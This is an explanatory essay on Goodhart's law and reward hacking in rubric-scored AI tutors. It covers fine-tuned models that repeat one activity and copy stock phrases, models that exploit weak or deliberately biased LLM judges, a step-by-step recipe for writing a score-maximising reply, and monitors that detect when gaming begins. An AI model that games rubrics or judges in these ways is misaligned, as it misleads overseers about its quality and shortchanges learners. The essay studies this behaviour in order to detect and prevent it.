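Goodhart's law has a weak form and a strong form. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

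M = G + ξ.

For a tutor, M is the rubric score, G is learning, and ξ is whatever changes the score without affecting learning. The weak and strong forms differ in how M and G are correlated among the options with the highest M. In the weak form, the correlation falls to about zero, so pushing M higher is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative, so pushing M higher does harm.

Which form applies depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. A reply can score very high because it is very good or because its discrepancy is very large. A top score remains a good sign if large discrepancies are rare enough, but if they are more common than equally large differences in quality, the top-ranked replies' scores will come mostly from discrepancy.

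El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, the correlation among the top options shrinks towards zero very slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. The estimate that choosing the best of 16 replies gains 0.35 standard deviations relied on this kind of favourable assumption. When the goal is instead bounded and the discrepancy follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the expected goal rises, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection.

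For that harmful case, their formula gives a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is meant for measures that are already very good, so it gives no usable limit for a correlation of 0.2. It does show that even a high correlation offers little protection if the discrepancies are heavy-tailed.

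Nobody has published the distribution of discrepancies for tutoring replies. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because most rubrics have a maximum score, which limits how large a discrepancy can be. The practical equivalent is to measure what share of full-mark replies teach badly and whether that share grows as training continues.

The same reasoning applies to training if the options are possible settings of the model's parameters rather than finished replies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies it this way and finds the same shift from useless to harmful as the tail of the discrepancy grows heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results also assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and defines the strong form as the goal falling toward its minimum while the measure rises. The effort model fits even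 this stricter definition, because learning ends at 1, its lowest value between v = 0 and v = 1.

### The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index

In the effort model, a little training helps and only heavy training does harm. But training can do harm from the start if it aims directly at the highest-scoring output and that output is absurd. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) built a score for teaching plans, trained a model on plans that maximised it, and asked educators to rate the results.

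The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index is meant to measure how well a plan suits a particular learner. The tutor reads an 80- to 120-word description of an invented learner and designs five activities. For each activity, it makes five decisions, with four options for each. The decisions concern the complexity of the content, the kind of thinking the task requires, the support, the way the learner engages with the material, and the approach to the subject.

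Five conditions determine which options are suitable: what the learner already knows, how far along they are, how they study (with guidance, with others or alone), how demanding their goal is, and what kind of subject they are studying. Drawing on theories of learning, the researchers made tables that give each option a value from −1 to +1 under each relevant condition. The score for a decision is the average of the two or three values that apply, and the index is the average score over all 25 decisions.

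A reader can use the published tables to work out a perfect-scoring plan for any learner. One of the researchers' examples is a novice who studies alone, is at the skill-building stage, and wants to remember and understand something in a formal subject.

| Decision | Highest-scoring option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Content complexity | Foundational exposition | 1.00 |
| Cognitive task | Iterative practice | 0.75 |
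| Support | Directive guidance | 1.00 |
| Engagement | Manipulative (handling given material) | 0.67 |
| Approach to the subject | Procedural | 1.00 |

An activity with these five choices scores 0.88. The first activity that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed for this learner scores 0.25. Since the conditions stay the same for all five activities, the highest-scoring plan uses the 0.88 activity five times. The learner would get foundational exposition and directive guidance from the first activity to the last.

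Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz had Gemini write plans for 2,000 learners, and the plans' average index was +0.29. Gemini's weights are closed, so they fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B instead. They trained it on target plans for 589 learners. To write these plans, they chose the highest-scoring option for every decision in every activity and described each choice with one of 100 stock phrases.

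Thirty-one educators then judged the plans on a scale from 1 to 5. All had a degree in education and were taking a graduate programme in AI and education. In the first round they rated Gemini's plans for 38 learners: the 30 with the lowest index and the 8 with the highest. Several weeks later they rated plans for the same learners again. The fine-tuned model's plans had replaced the 30 low-index ones, while the other 8 were unchanged. The educators did not know about the index or the swap.

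| Plans | Index before | Index after | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 replaced | +0.05 | +0.42 | 4.46 | 3.03 |
| 8 unchanged | +0.59 | +0.59 | 4.39 | 4.51 |

In every plan, the fine-tuned model made each of the five decisions the same way in all five activities. Before training, the stand-in had not done this in any of its plans. The fine-tuned model did the same for 200 learners who were not in the training data, and its index for them was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for the untrained stand-in.

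The average score did not reveal a failure in the quality the index was supposed to measure. For the cognitive task, the fine-tuned model gave all 200 new learners iterative practice, whatever their needs. Its score on that decision fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on the other four decisions still raised the average.

The 0.04 figure is also evidence against the researchers' claim that the model had settled on the exact optimum in every case, including for learners it had not seen. In their tables, the best cognitive task scores at least 0.25 under any combination of conditions. The model had learned to repeat one option, as a perfect plan does, but it often repeated the wrong one. An analysis of its weights supports this, since most of the change was in the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into words. Of the 750 descriptions the model wrote for the 30 rated learners,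 it copied 748 word for word from the bank.

### Why repetition maximises an average

The general argument takes two lines. Let a plan consist of activities x₁, …, xₙ, let c be the fixed conditions, and let f(x; c) be the score of a single activity. If x* is the activity with the highest score under c, then

f(xᵢ; c) ≤ f(x*; c) for every i, so (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ; c) ≤ f(x*; c),

and the plan x*, x*, …, x* reaches that limit.

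The proof holds no matter how good f is. Even if better experts wrote better tables, repetition would still get the top score. This supports Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz's main point, that the problem is the form of the score.

The proof allows other plans to score equally well, because two activities can tie. In 4 of the 9 combinations of goal and prior knowledge, the index's tables have a tie for the best content complexity. For a novice whose goal is to evaluate or create, all four options score zero, so any mixture of them scores the same. In such cases, the repetition in the training targets came partly from how the researchers broke ties.

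The argument also fails if the conditions change from one activity to the next. The score is then an average of f(xᵢ; cᵢ), and the best choice under c₁ may be a poor one under c₂. Conditions change in any real conversation. Once the student with the bracket problem has corrected the line to 3x + 12 = 27, a second reply pointing to the missing 12 would be wrong, and a judge who reads the whole exchange should mark it down. The argument fails too if the score includes a term for the whole sequence, such as credit for withdrawing support over time.

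Google's educators rated entire conversations, and some of their 25 statements concern adaptation to the learner. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz therefore go too far when they write that every rubric-based teaching score they know of shares the index's structure. For rubrics that grade single replies in a live conversation, the risk is that a tutor repeats a template rather than a whole reply. It can earn marks in every turn by praising something, pointing to a line and asking a question, even though the line and the question differ.

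Changing conditions create another risk when the tutor can influence them. Suppose a good hint to a stuck student earns 1 point and a suitable reply to a student who has understood earns 0.8. The tutor would then get the highest average score by keeping the student stuck.

### What the educators' ratings can show

The study had no learners, so it provides evidence only about expert opinion. Testing students without help might have shown that they learned less from the repetitive plans, or that five rounds of directed practice did a novice no harm.

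More surprisingly, the index did not match the educators' ratings even before the training. Across Gemini's 38 original plans, the correlation between index and rating was −0.15 and not statistically significant. The plans with the lowest index received slightly higher ratings than those with the highest. Because the index had not been shown to be a good measure by the educators' standard before the training, the study doesn't show a good measure getting worse when it becomes a target, as Goodhart's law describes.

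The researchers point to a ceiling effect. In the first round, 90% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, which left little variation for any measure to predict. They recommend that future studies include deliberately poor plans. Another possible reason is that one of the five conditions, the learner's progress, was barely evident in the descriptions. Gemini, the stand-in and a simple text classifier could hardly infer it from them. The index therefore scored some decisions using information that the educators probably didn't have either.

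The ratings may have fallen because the fine-tuned model's choices were repetitive, but its descriptions had also become generic. They averaged 11.9 words, down from 16.7 in the originals, and the share of their words that also appeared in the learner's description fell from 21% to 3%. An educator might reasonably mark down a plan that never mentions the learner, even if its activities were varied.

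Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz accept that they cannot fully separate the two causes, but reply that educators specifically noticed the repetition even though the activity descriptions were worded differently. When asked for a plan's weakest aspect, educators mentioned monotony in 19% to 25% of their comments on the fine-tuned model's plans, depending on who coded the comments, and in at most 3% of their comments on the original plans. Educators who mentioned monotony gave an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from those who did not.

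Repetition therefore mattered to some educators. But even with those who named another weakness, the plans scored 3.2, more than a point below the original 4.46. Some of these educators may have noticed the repetition but thought another fault was worse. A cleaner test, which the researchers propose, would keep the repetitive choices and let the model write its own descriptions.

Educators didn't rate the stand-in's plans from before the fine-tuning, so the drop from 4.46 to 3.03 could reflect the change of model as well as the change in the kind of plan. The researchers respond that the untrained stand-in was very close to Gemini on everything they could compute for these 30 learners. Its index was 0.06 against Gemini's 0.05, its rate of repetition was within a percentage point of Gemini's, and its descriptions referred to the learner about as often. This makes it unlikely that the change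 of model explains the whole drop. But educators might still have noticed a difference in quality that these measures miss, which is the kind of difference the study is about.

The researchers also trained other versions of the stand-in on plans that kept their variety. These versions recovered at most about a third of the gain in the index, and the researchers conclude that in practice a high index requires repetition. The results support that conclusion less than they first appear to, because each version corrected only one of the five decisions, so we should expect a much smaller gain.

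They also rescored the existing plans for a learner who moves up a stage every two activities and counts as informed from the third. Repetition then remained the best plan in only 45 of the 432 combinations of conditions. The fine-tuned model's advantage over Gemini shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, and ranged from −0.02 to 0.15 on faster and slower schedules. But the plans that the educators preferred never scored clearly higher, and changes in the score did not correspond to changes in the ratings. Removing the absurd maximum was evidently not enough to make the score agree with experts. The researchers only rescored old plans, so it is still unknown whether a model trained on the new score would write better ones.

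### TutorMoments

The Pedagogical Adaptivity Index was built for one study, but the same question arises for *TutorMoments* (2026), a benchmark that developers may use. It also arises for the mildest form of pressure, which is telling the tutor in its prompt what counts as good. *TutorMoments*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released as a preview, tests whether a tutor helps when a student needs help and holds back when the student is ready for more.

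*When Help is Unhelpful*, the paper by Zhang, Ross and colleagues that accompanies TutorMoments, objects that earlier benchmarks reward one kind of behaviour regardless of the situation. For example, MRBench penalises revealing the answer, and MathTutorBench favours replies that give support instead of the answer. For TutorMoments, 27 experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real one-to-one sessions with pupils in grades 2 to 7. They marked moments when the tutor should have given support (scaffolding) or asked more of the pupil (pushing for rigour). Teachers who judged the same moment often disagreed. They were unanimous on whether it called for support in 68% of cases and on whether it called for rigour in 63%, and majority votes settled the rest.

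The test uses 520 of these moments, half of each kind. A language model takes over from the human tutor and writes three turns, while another model plays the pupil. A judge, also a language model, then decides whether the tutor gave support, pushed for rigour, or over-scaffolded, meaning it did more of the pupil's thinking than the moment required.

Zhang and colleagues gave each of seven models two prompts. The plain one told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The other, which they call evaluation-aware, described the choice between support and rigour and named the two failures being scored, over-scaffolding and missed chances to push. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the plain prompt. The last column compares the tutor's mix of moves in the two kinds of moment using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the mixes are identical.

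| Tutor | Appropriate support | Appropriate rigour | Difference in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62 → 0.86 | 0.21 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 → 0.83 | 0.09 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.22 → 0.71 | 0.12 → 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 → 0.89 | 0.16 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.20 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.27 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.53 | 0.05 → 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.49 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.49 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
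| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.02 → 0.40 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| Human tutors | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With the plain prompt, the models mostly explained and asked leading questions. Five of the seven over-scaffolded in more than half of the moments, and all seven pushed for rigour in fewer than a quarter of the moments that called for it. The human tutors did no better on rigour, but they are a poor standard here because the teachers were asked to look for moments where the tutoring could have gone better.

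Every score rose with the evaluation-aware prompt, often steeply, but the models used a narrower range of moves. In moments that called for rigour, almost all of the change in their behaviour came from asking pupils to justify their answers. Across both kinds of moment, most of the models asked for a justification between 2.8 and 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did. The prompt had given three examples of rigour (a harder task, a justification and a transfer to a new problem), but the models relied on justification. Ai2 notes that human tutors used more varied strategies and were much more likely to step back and let pupils work alone.

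Asking for a justification is a well-supported teaching strategy, so a tutor that does it more often may well have improved. The last column of the table helps to distinguish a tutor that has learned when to ask from one that only asks more often. After the change of prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's moves differed much more between the two kinds of moment. Claude Opus 4.8's score for rigour quadrupled, but its moves differed no more between the two than before.

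Under the scoring rule, a tutor gets credit in a support moment if it gives support without overdoing it, even if it also pushes for rigour in the same three turns. Likewise, it loses no credit for giving support in a rigour moment. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore to give a light hint and then ask "How do you know?" in all 520 moments, whichever kind they are. Zhang and colleagues added the comparison of moves because they saw that similar behaviour everywhere could score well. A developer who trained on the headline scores would do well to report that comparison alongside them.

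As with the index, none of this is evidence about learning. Zhang and colleagues say they have not tested whether higher-scoring tutors help real pupils learn more. The rigour scores also depend on a judge that missed almost half of the pushes for rigour that teachers noted.

### Writing out the score-maximising output

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz recommend that anyone who publishes a benchmark also publish its "argmax", an example of what would earn a perfect score. A developer can produce one for any rubric in an afternoon, without training a model.

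1. Write down exactly how the score is calculated: which items count, with what weights, over how many turns, and how much of the conversation the judge sees.
2. For each item, write the shortest text that would earn the credit without using any information about the student. If there is no such text, note what the tutor would have to know.
3. Combine these texts into one reply and repeat it, or its template, for as many turns as the score covers.
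4. Give the same output to several students with different needs, and score it each time.
5. Write a reply that an experienced teacher would prefer for each student, score that as well, and compare.

Scoring well without doing well is generally called reward hacking. *CARE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for language models in general, counts a response as reward hacking if its quality is much lower than that of a reference response with a similar score. The last step matches this definition. *CARE* also distinguishes flawed rubric items, which need rewriting, from incomplete coverage, which needs a new item.

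This example of the check uses three common rubric items, each worth one point per turn: the reply does not reveal the answer, it gives a hint or other support, and it asks the student to explain their reasoning.

| Item | Cheapest way to earn it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reveal the answer | Say nothing specific: "What could you try next?" | A student who has run out of ideas |
| Gives a hint or other support | Break every problem into tiny steps | A student who could have done it alone |
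| Asks for an explanation | End each message with "How do you know?" | A student who has just explained |

For the equation 3(x + 4) = 27, this reply earns all three points: "You've made a good start. Look again at the line where the brackets disappear. How do you know it follows from the line above?"

The reply is a good one for the student who wrote 3x + 4 = 27. It also gets full marks with a student who has correctly found x = 5, although it wrongly suggests a mistake. It gets full marks again with a student who has already read it three times and is still stuck. A teacher might show that last student a fully worked solution to a similar equation before returning to this one. That would earn two points out of three, because it doesn't ask for an explanation.

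MRBench has an item requiring the reply to point accurately to a genuine mistake. With that item added, the template loses a point when the student was right, and the tutor has to read the student's work to earn it. The template still earns the point when the student is stuck, because the mistake is genuine and the reply does point to it. To catch that case, a judge would have to see the earlier turns and have an item that refers to them, so the criterion would apply to a whole sequence of turns.

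*RubricArmor* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same kind of omission, in a rubric that a language model wrote. The rubric for a question involving a capital city checked only whether the capital was right, so a response with the right capital and a separate factual error received full marks.

The check can show that a rubric is unsafe to train on, but passing it is weaker evidence that the rubric is safe. Training searches far more widely than a person can, and it reinforces whatever the judge credits, even if the judge is wrong or the rubric's author meant something else. A developer can partly address this by generating several hundred replies to the same student, having the judge score them, and reading the top ten. If those ten would suit almost any other student equally well, training on the score will probably produce more replies like them.

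## Choosing and testing the judge

When a reply that would teach badly scores high, the judge may have made an error or the rubric may have left something out. Suppose a rubric item for the bracket mistake reads "explains why the 3 multiplies the 4". A judge that gives credit for "Remember to expand the whole bracket" has made an error, because that reply doesn't explain why. A reply that explains the rule in full, corrects every line and leaves the student only the final division does meet the item, but the rubric fails to check how much of the work is left to the student.

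Both faults raise the score, but they need different remedies. A better judge would stop crediting the first reply but would still credit the second, so fixing the second fault requires changing the rubric. To tell the faults apart, a developer can have a more careful judge grade the same replies against the same rubric, then give an overall verdict without it. If the careful judge doesn't give the credit, the first judge was wrong. If it gives the credit but rates the reply poorly overall, the rubric has probably left something out.

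### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports both comparisons. The researchers, who work at the data company Scale AI, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medicine and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

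Let wₖ be the weight of item k, negative for a fault, and let gₖ be 1 if the judge finds that the item describes the reply and 0 if not. The reward is

reward = [ Σ wₖgₖ over positive items + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative items ] / Σ |wₖ| over all items.

The model therefore earns points for each fault it avoids as well as each quality it shows. On the six invented criteria for the bracket mistake, the original reply earned 6 of 13 points under TutorBench's formula, or 46%. Under this formula, it earns 5 more for withholding the answer, for a total of 11 out of 18, or 61%. An empty reply would still earn those 5 points out of 18.

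To check the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three stronger models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), not used in training, grade the same replies. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the items that the training judge credited now but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject.

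Suppose the judge newly credits three items of weight 5 and five items of weight 1, for a total weight of 20. If the whole panel rejects two of the weight-5 items and one of the weight-1 items, the rate is the rejected share of that weight, 11/20, or 55%. If a single panel member accepts one of the rejected weight-5 items, the rate falls to 6/20, or 30%. Requiring unanimity makes it harder for a credit to count as wrong.

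| Training run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agrees with the panel on 83% of items can still have a high rate of wrong credit, because most replies failed most items and each item correctly marked as unmet counts as agreement. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of all items and missed 6.8%. If replies truly met about 30% of items, roughly what the untrained model managed, the judge would credit 30 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 33.5% of them, and 10.3/33.5, or 31%, of its credits would be wrong. The same calculation gives 15% for the strong judge. Training rewards the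 model for credited items, so the developer should check the share of credits that are wrong before the overall agreement.

Training with the weak judge still helped at first. By the panel's grading, the medical model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The weak judge's score kept climbing, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop around step 250. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, similarly rose from 0.21 at the start to 0.29 at step 200 and ended at 0.28. With the strong judge, they reached 0.32 and stayed there.

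The problem also occurred with larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run against the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. They ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

The panel also makes mistakes. Measured against the judgments of medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores (an average of accuracy on passes and on failures, with 100 as perfect) of 79 to 81. The strong judge scored 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Although the two judges differed by four or five points on ordinary replies, the amount of undeserved credit the trained model received differed greatly depending on the judge.

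### Three kinds of wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The tutoring examples below are invented.

| Kind of error | Share | Invented item | Invented reply that gets credit anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound item is enough | 36.0% | "Points to the faulty line and asks the student to explain it" | "Look again at 3x + 4." |
| The judge fills in something unstated | 34.6% | "Explains why the 3 multiplies the 4" | "Be careful when you expand brackets." |
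| A related idea passes for the required one | 29.4% | "Identifies that the student multiplied only the first term" | "You have mixed up the order of operations." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one. The proportions of each type of error were almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. They are approximate because language models described and sorted the errors.

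For a tutoring rubric, the first kind of error is the easiest to reduce, because an item such as "points to the line and asks for an explanation" can be split into two. The second may be the most harmful, because a judge can use its mathematical knowledge to fill in a missing reason that the student needs and can't supply.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge did not make the medical model better overall. When the panel compared the trained model with the original using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the two without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the replies from 1 to 7:

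| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded replies for including things. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that reward the absence of something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence items that replies satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these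 are correlations, and that testing the explanation would require changing the weights and training again.

In the comparison without rubrics, the judges were prompted to consider five qualities, including conciseness, and to pay special attention to factual correctness. A prompt focused mainly on coverage might have favoured the trained model, and no doctors compared the replies. But a fall of 0.85 points in factual correctness is more than a difference in preference.

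A second rubric would not have revealed the decline, since a held-out measure built like the training measure can leave out the same things. On HealthBench's questions, the model's rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 during the same training, while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

These percentages come from single answers to medical and scientific questions, with no student trying to learn, so they should not be applied to tutoring. The imbalance may still carry over. Five of the six invented criteria for the bracket mistake, worth 13 of the 18 points, reward the presence of something, as do seven of MRBench's eight dimensions. Extra completeness also does more harm in tutoring, because the added sentence may give away the step the student was about to take. However, MRBench has only eight general items for a tutor to satisfy, and TutorBench heavily penalizes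 revealing the answer, a protection the medical rubrics mostly lacked.

### How training finds a judge's bias

A judge can also be biased toward something that isn't in the rubric, such as length or a confident tone. Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to see which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases. One judge graded each reply against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the score whenever the reply had a chosen feature: certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or praise of itself. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the combined score and tracked the two parts separately.

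In six of the eight combinations of bias and task, the model learned to exploit the bias. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

How long this took depended on how often the feature accompanied good replies early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good replies than in poor ones.

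| Task | What the biased judge favoured | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

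In both tasks, a higher odds ratio went with an earlier start. Training for quality makes a feature with a high odds ratio more common for legitimate reasons, so the model comes across the bonus more often. There were only six runs, and the bonus was large, given that Wang and colleagues counted any rubric score above 0.5 as success. Natural biases may be weaker and take longer to affect training.

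A tutor's developer can calculate the same ratio before training. If 40 of 100 good replies open with praise and 25 of 100 poor ones do, the ratio is (40/60)/(25/75) = 2. If the judge turned out to give higher scores for praise, it might be one of the first things the tutor overused to raise its score, even though good tutors do praise students.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to detect when gaming begins. It received the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early replies with late ones, hypothesized what had changed, counted how often that feature appeared and narrowed down when the change began. Across the six runs, the best version's estimate was off from the reference step by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed the gaming in three runs. A reply full of praise can look normal on its own, and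 the problem shows only when thousands of later replies open the same way. All six runs contained gaming, so the test could not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### How well judges grade tutoring

Judging a tutor is difficult even before anyone trains against the judge. In the BEA 2025 shared task, a public competition, more than 50 teams built systems to predict human labels on tutors' replies to mistakes in mathematics. The data extended Maurya and colleagues' MRBench collection. The organisers, Kochmar and colleagues (2025), report that the best macro-F1 scores with three possible labels ranged from 58 for whether the reply gave guidance to 72 for whether it identified the mistake. In a separate track, the best system scored 97 at identifying which of nine tutors had written a reply. Each tutor's style is evidently much easier to recognise than the quality of its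 teaching, so a system that learns from such labels could rely on style instead.

Part of the difficulty lies in the human labels, since *TutorMoments* found that experienced teachers often disagreed. A judge cannot agree closely with teachers who disagree with each other, so when they often disagree about an item, it may be better to rewrite the item than to look for another judge.

Comparing two replies may be easier than labelling one. In *MathTutorBench*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a small reward model, which scores each reply with a single number, and tested it on 482 pairs of replies. Each pair contained a novice tutor's real reply and an expert's revision of it. The reward model preferred the expert's version 84% of the time. General language models given a description of good teaching did so less than 70% of the time. Reward models trained on ordinary chat preferences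 did little better than the 50% expected by chance, so being able to recognise a pleasant chat reply apparently helps little in recognising good teaching.

The 84% applies to replies that people wrote without trying to get a high score from the reward model. In part of the model's training data, the preferred reply was a teacher's question and the rejected one came from a worked solution, so the model may have learned to favour questions simply because they are questions. GPT-4o's replies scored higher than human teachers' replies in 50% of comparisons with a simple prompt, and in 82% with a prompt that asked for guiding questions and similar behaviour. The second prompt may have made GPT-4o teach better, or it may have described what the reward model scores highly. Macina and colleagues warn that models could exploit the score, and suggest using it to choose which models to test with students.

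*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analyses 2,444 of the human-labelled replies from the BEA data to find what distinguishes highly rated ones. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun added up each reply's labels for identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and making the next step clear. They compared replies to the same student, which rules out differences in how hard the problem was. The features in the table are on a common scale, so a larger number means a stronger association.

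| Feature of the reply | Association with rated quality |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +0.65 |
| Presses the student to check accuracy | +0.59 |
| Restates what the student said | +0.35 |
| Presses the student for reasoning | +0.21 |
| Length | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Politeness | −0.16 |
| Language of action and control | −0.69 |

Once the other features were controlled for, raters did not reward length or politeness, which is reassuring because a language model can easily add both. But varied vocabulary was more strongly associated with the raters' scores than any of the teaching moves. Varied vocabulary may be a by-product of fuller explanations, but a judge trained on these labels could still learn to reward the vocabulary itself.

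The measures of the teaching moves were also imperfect. The classifier that detected pressing for accuracy had an AUC of only 0.61 against human labels, where 0.5 is guessing, even though the test used the replies it was most confident about. The associations are also with ratings of single replies, not with learning.

A judge's errors matter more when they differ between tutors, because a judge that is five points too generous to every tutor still ranks them correctly. *CSTutorBench* (2026), which compares small models as programming tutors, first tried small models as judges and found them far too lenient. It then switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and revised the judge's instructions and rubric through four versions. The final judge's overall scores were within seven percentage points of human scores for three tutors, but were further off for a fourth, deepseek-r1:8b. The published ranking puts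 that tutor at 77%, just below two others at 78% and 79%, so judge error could easily explain its position relative to them.

Three teaching assistants checked the judge in *ExplainRoute* (2026) by rating 200 replies on the same rubric. The judge had scored an adaptive programming tutor slightly below one that always asked Socratic questions, while the assistants found no difference. By both sets of ratings, adapting brought no reliable gain over a fixed strategy. But in a preregistered audit, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the ordering for helpfulness reversed between judges on two of three base models, so an improvement that appears in only one judge's scores may not be real.

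### Tests before training

The developer needs a set of replies that at least two teachers have labelled on each rubric item. It should include many replies that the judge credits, because training will exploit credits that the judge gives wrongly. If teachers confirm all 60 of the judge's credits in the set for an item, the true share of wrong credits could still be as high as about 5%. If they reject 15 of 100, the true share is probably between 9% and 23%.

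Ordinary replies may contain few of the near misses that training will find, so the developer should write some. Each of these edits to a good reply on the bracket mistake has a known correct result:

| Edit | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| Add "Great effort!" and bullet points | Change nothing except a mark for tone |
| Double the length with true but irrelevant remarks | Give no new credit |
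| Keep the rule but delete the reason for it | Withdraw credit for the explanation |
| Replace the rule with a related one that does not apply | Withdraw credit for the diagnosis |
| Turn the answer into a question: "Could x be 5?" | Apply the penalty for revealing the answer |

The last edit is a known loophole. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors over whole conversations, explicitly instructs its judge to treat a question that contains the key step as if the tutor had stated that step. The judge must also quote the tutor's words before it rejects a conversation, so a person can check the decision in seconds. It grades each conversation three times and takes the majority verdict. If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, but voting doesn't help if the judge misreads a reply the same way every time.

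*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of judges that score essays, separates several faults that a single agreement figure combines. They include severity (how harsh a judge is on average), halo (letting a good impression on one quality raise the marks for others), inconsistency when a judge regrades the same work, and changes between versions of the same judge. A developer should use the same version of the judge throughout a training run, or a change in the judge could be mistaken for a change in the tutor.

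When the purpose is to compare two versions of a tutor, a modest number of human labels can correct the judge. For each version separately,

corrected average = judge's average over all replies + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled replies.

Suppose the judge gives the old tutor 60 and the new one 72. On the labelled replies, teachers score the old tutor 2 points below the judge and the new one 15 points below. The corrected averages are 58 and 57, so the apparent improvement disappears. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the judge instead hides an improvement. A developer tells a feedback tool to write more plainly, and a judge that favours long text finds no measurable effect. After a correction of this kind, the plainer version scores higher. The judge is still biased, but the labelled sample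 shows by how much. That sample must include replies from both versions, because the judge's bias may differ between them.

### Checks during training

These tests check the judge only on replies from an untrained tutor. Training changes the replies, so the developer has to repeat the main test on new ones. Measuring the exploitation rate does this directly. If a panel of three judges is too expensive, a second judge from another model family can replace it. Rereading a random sample of the new credits would cost even less.

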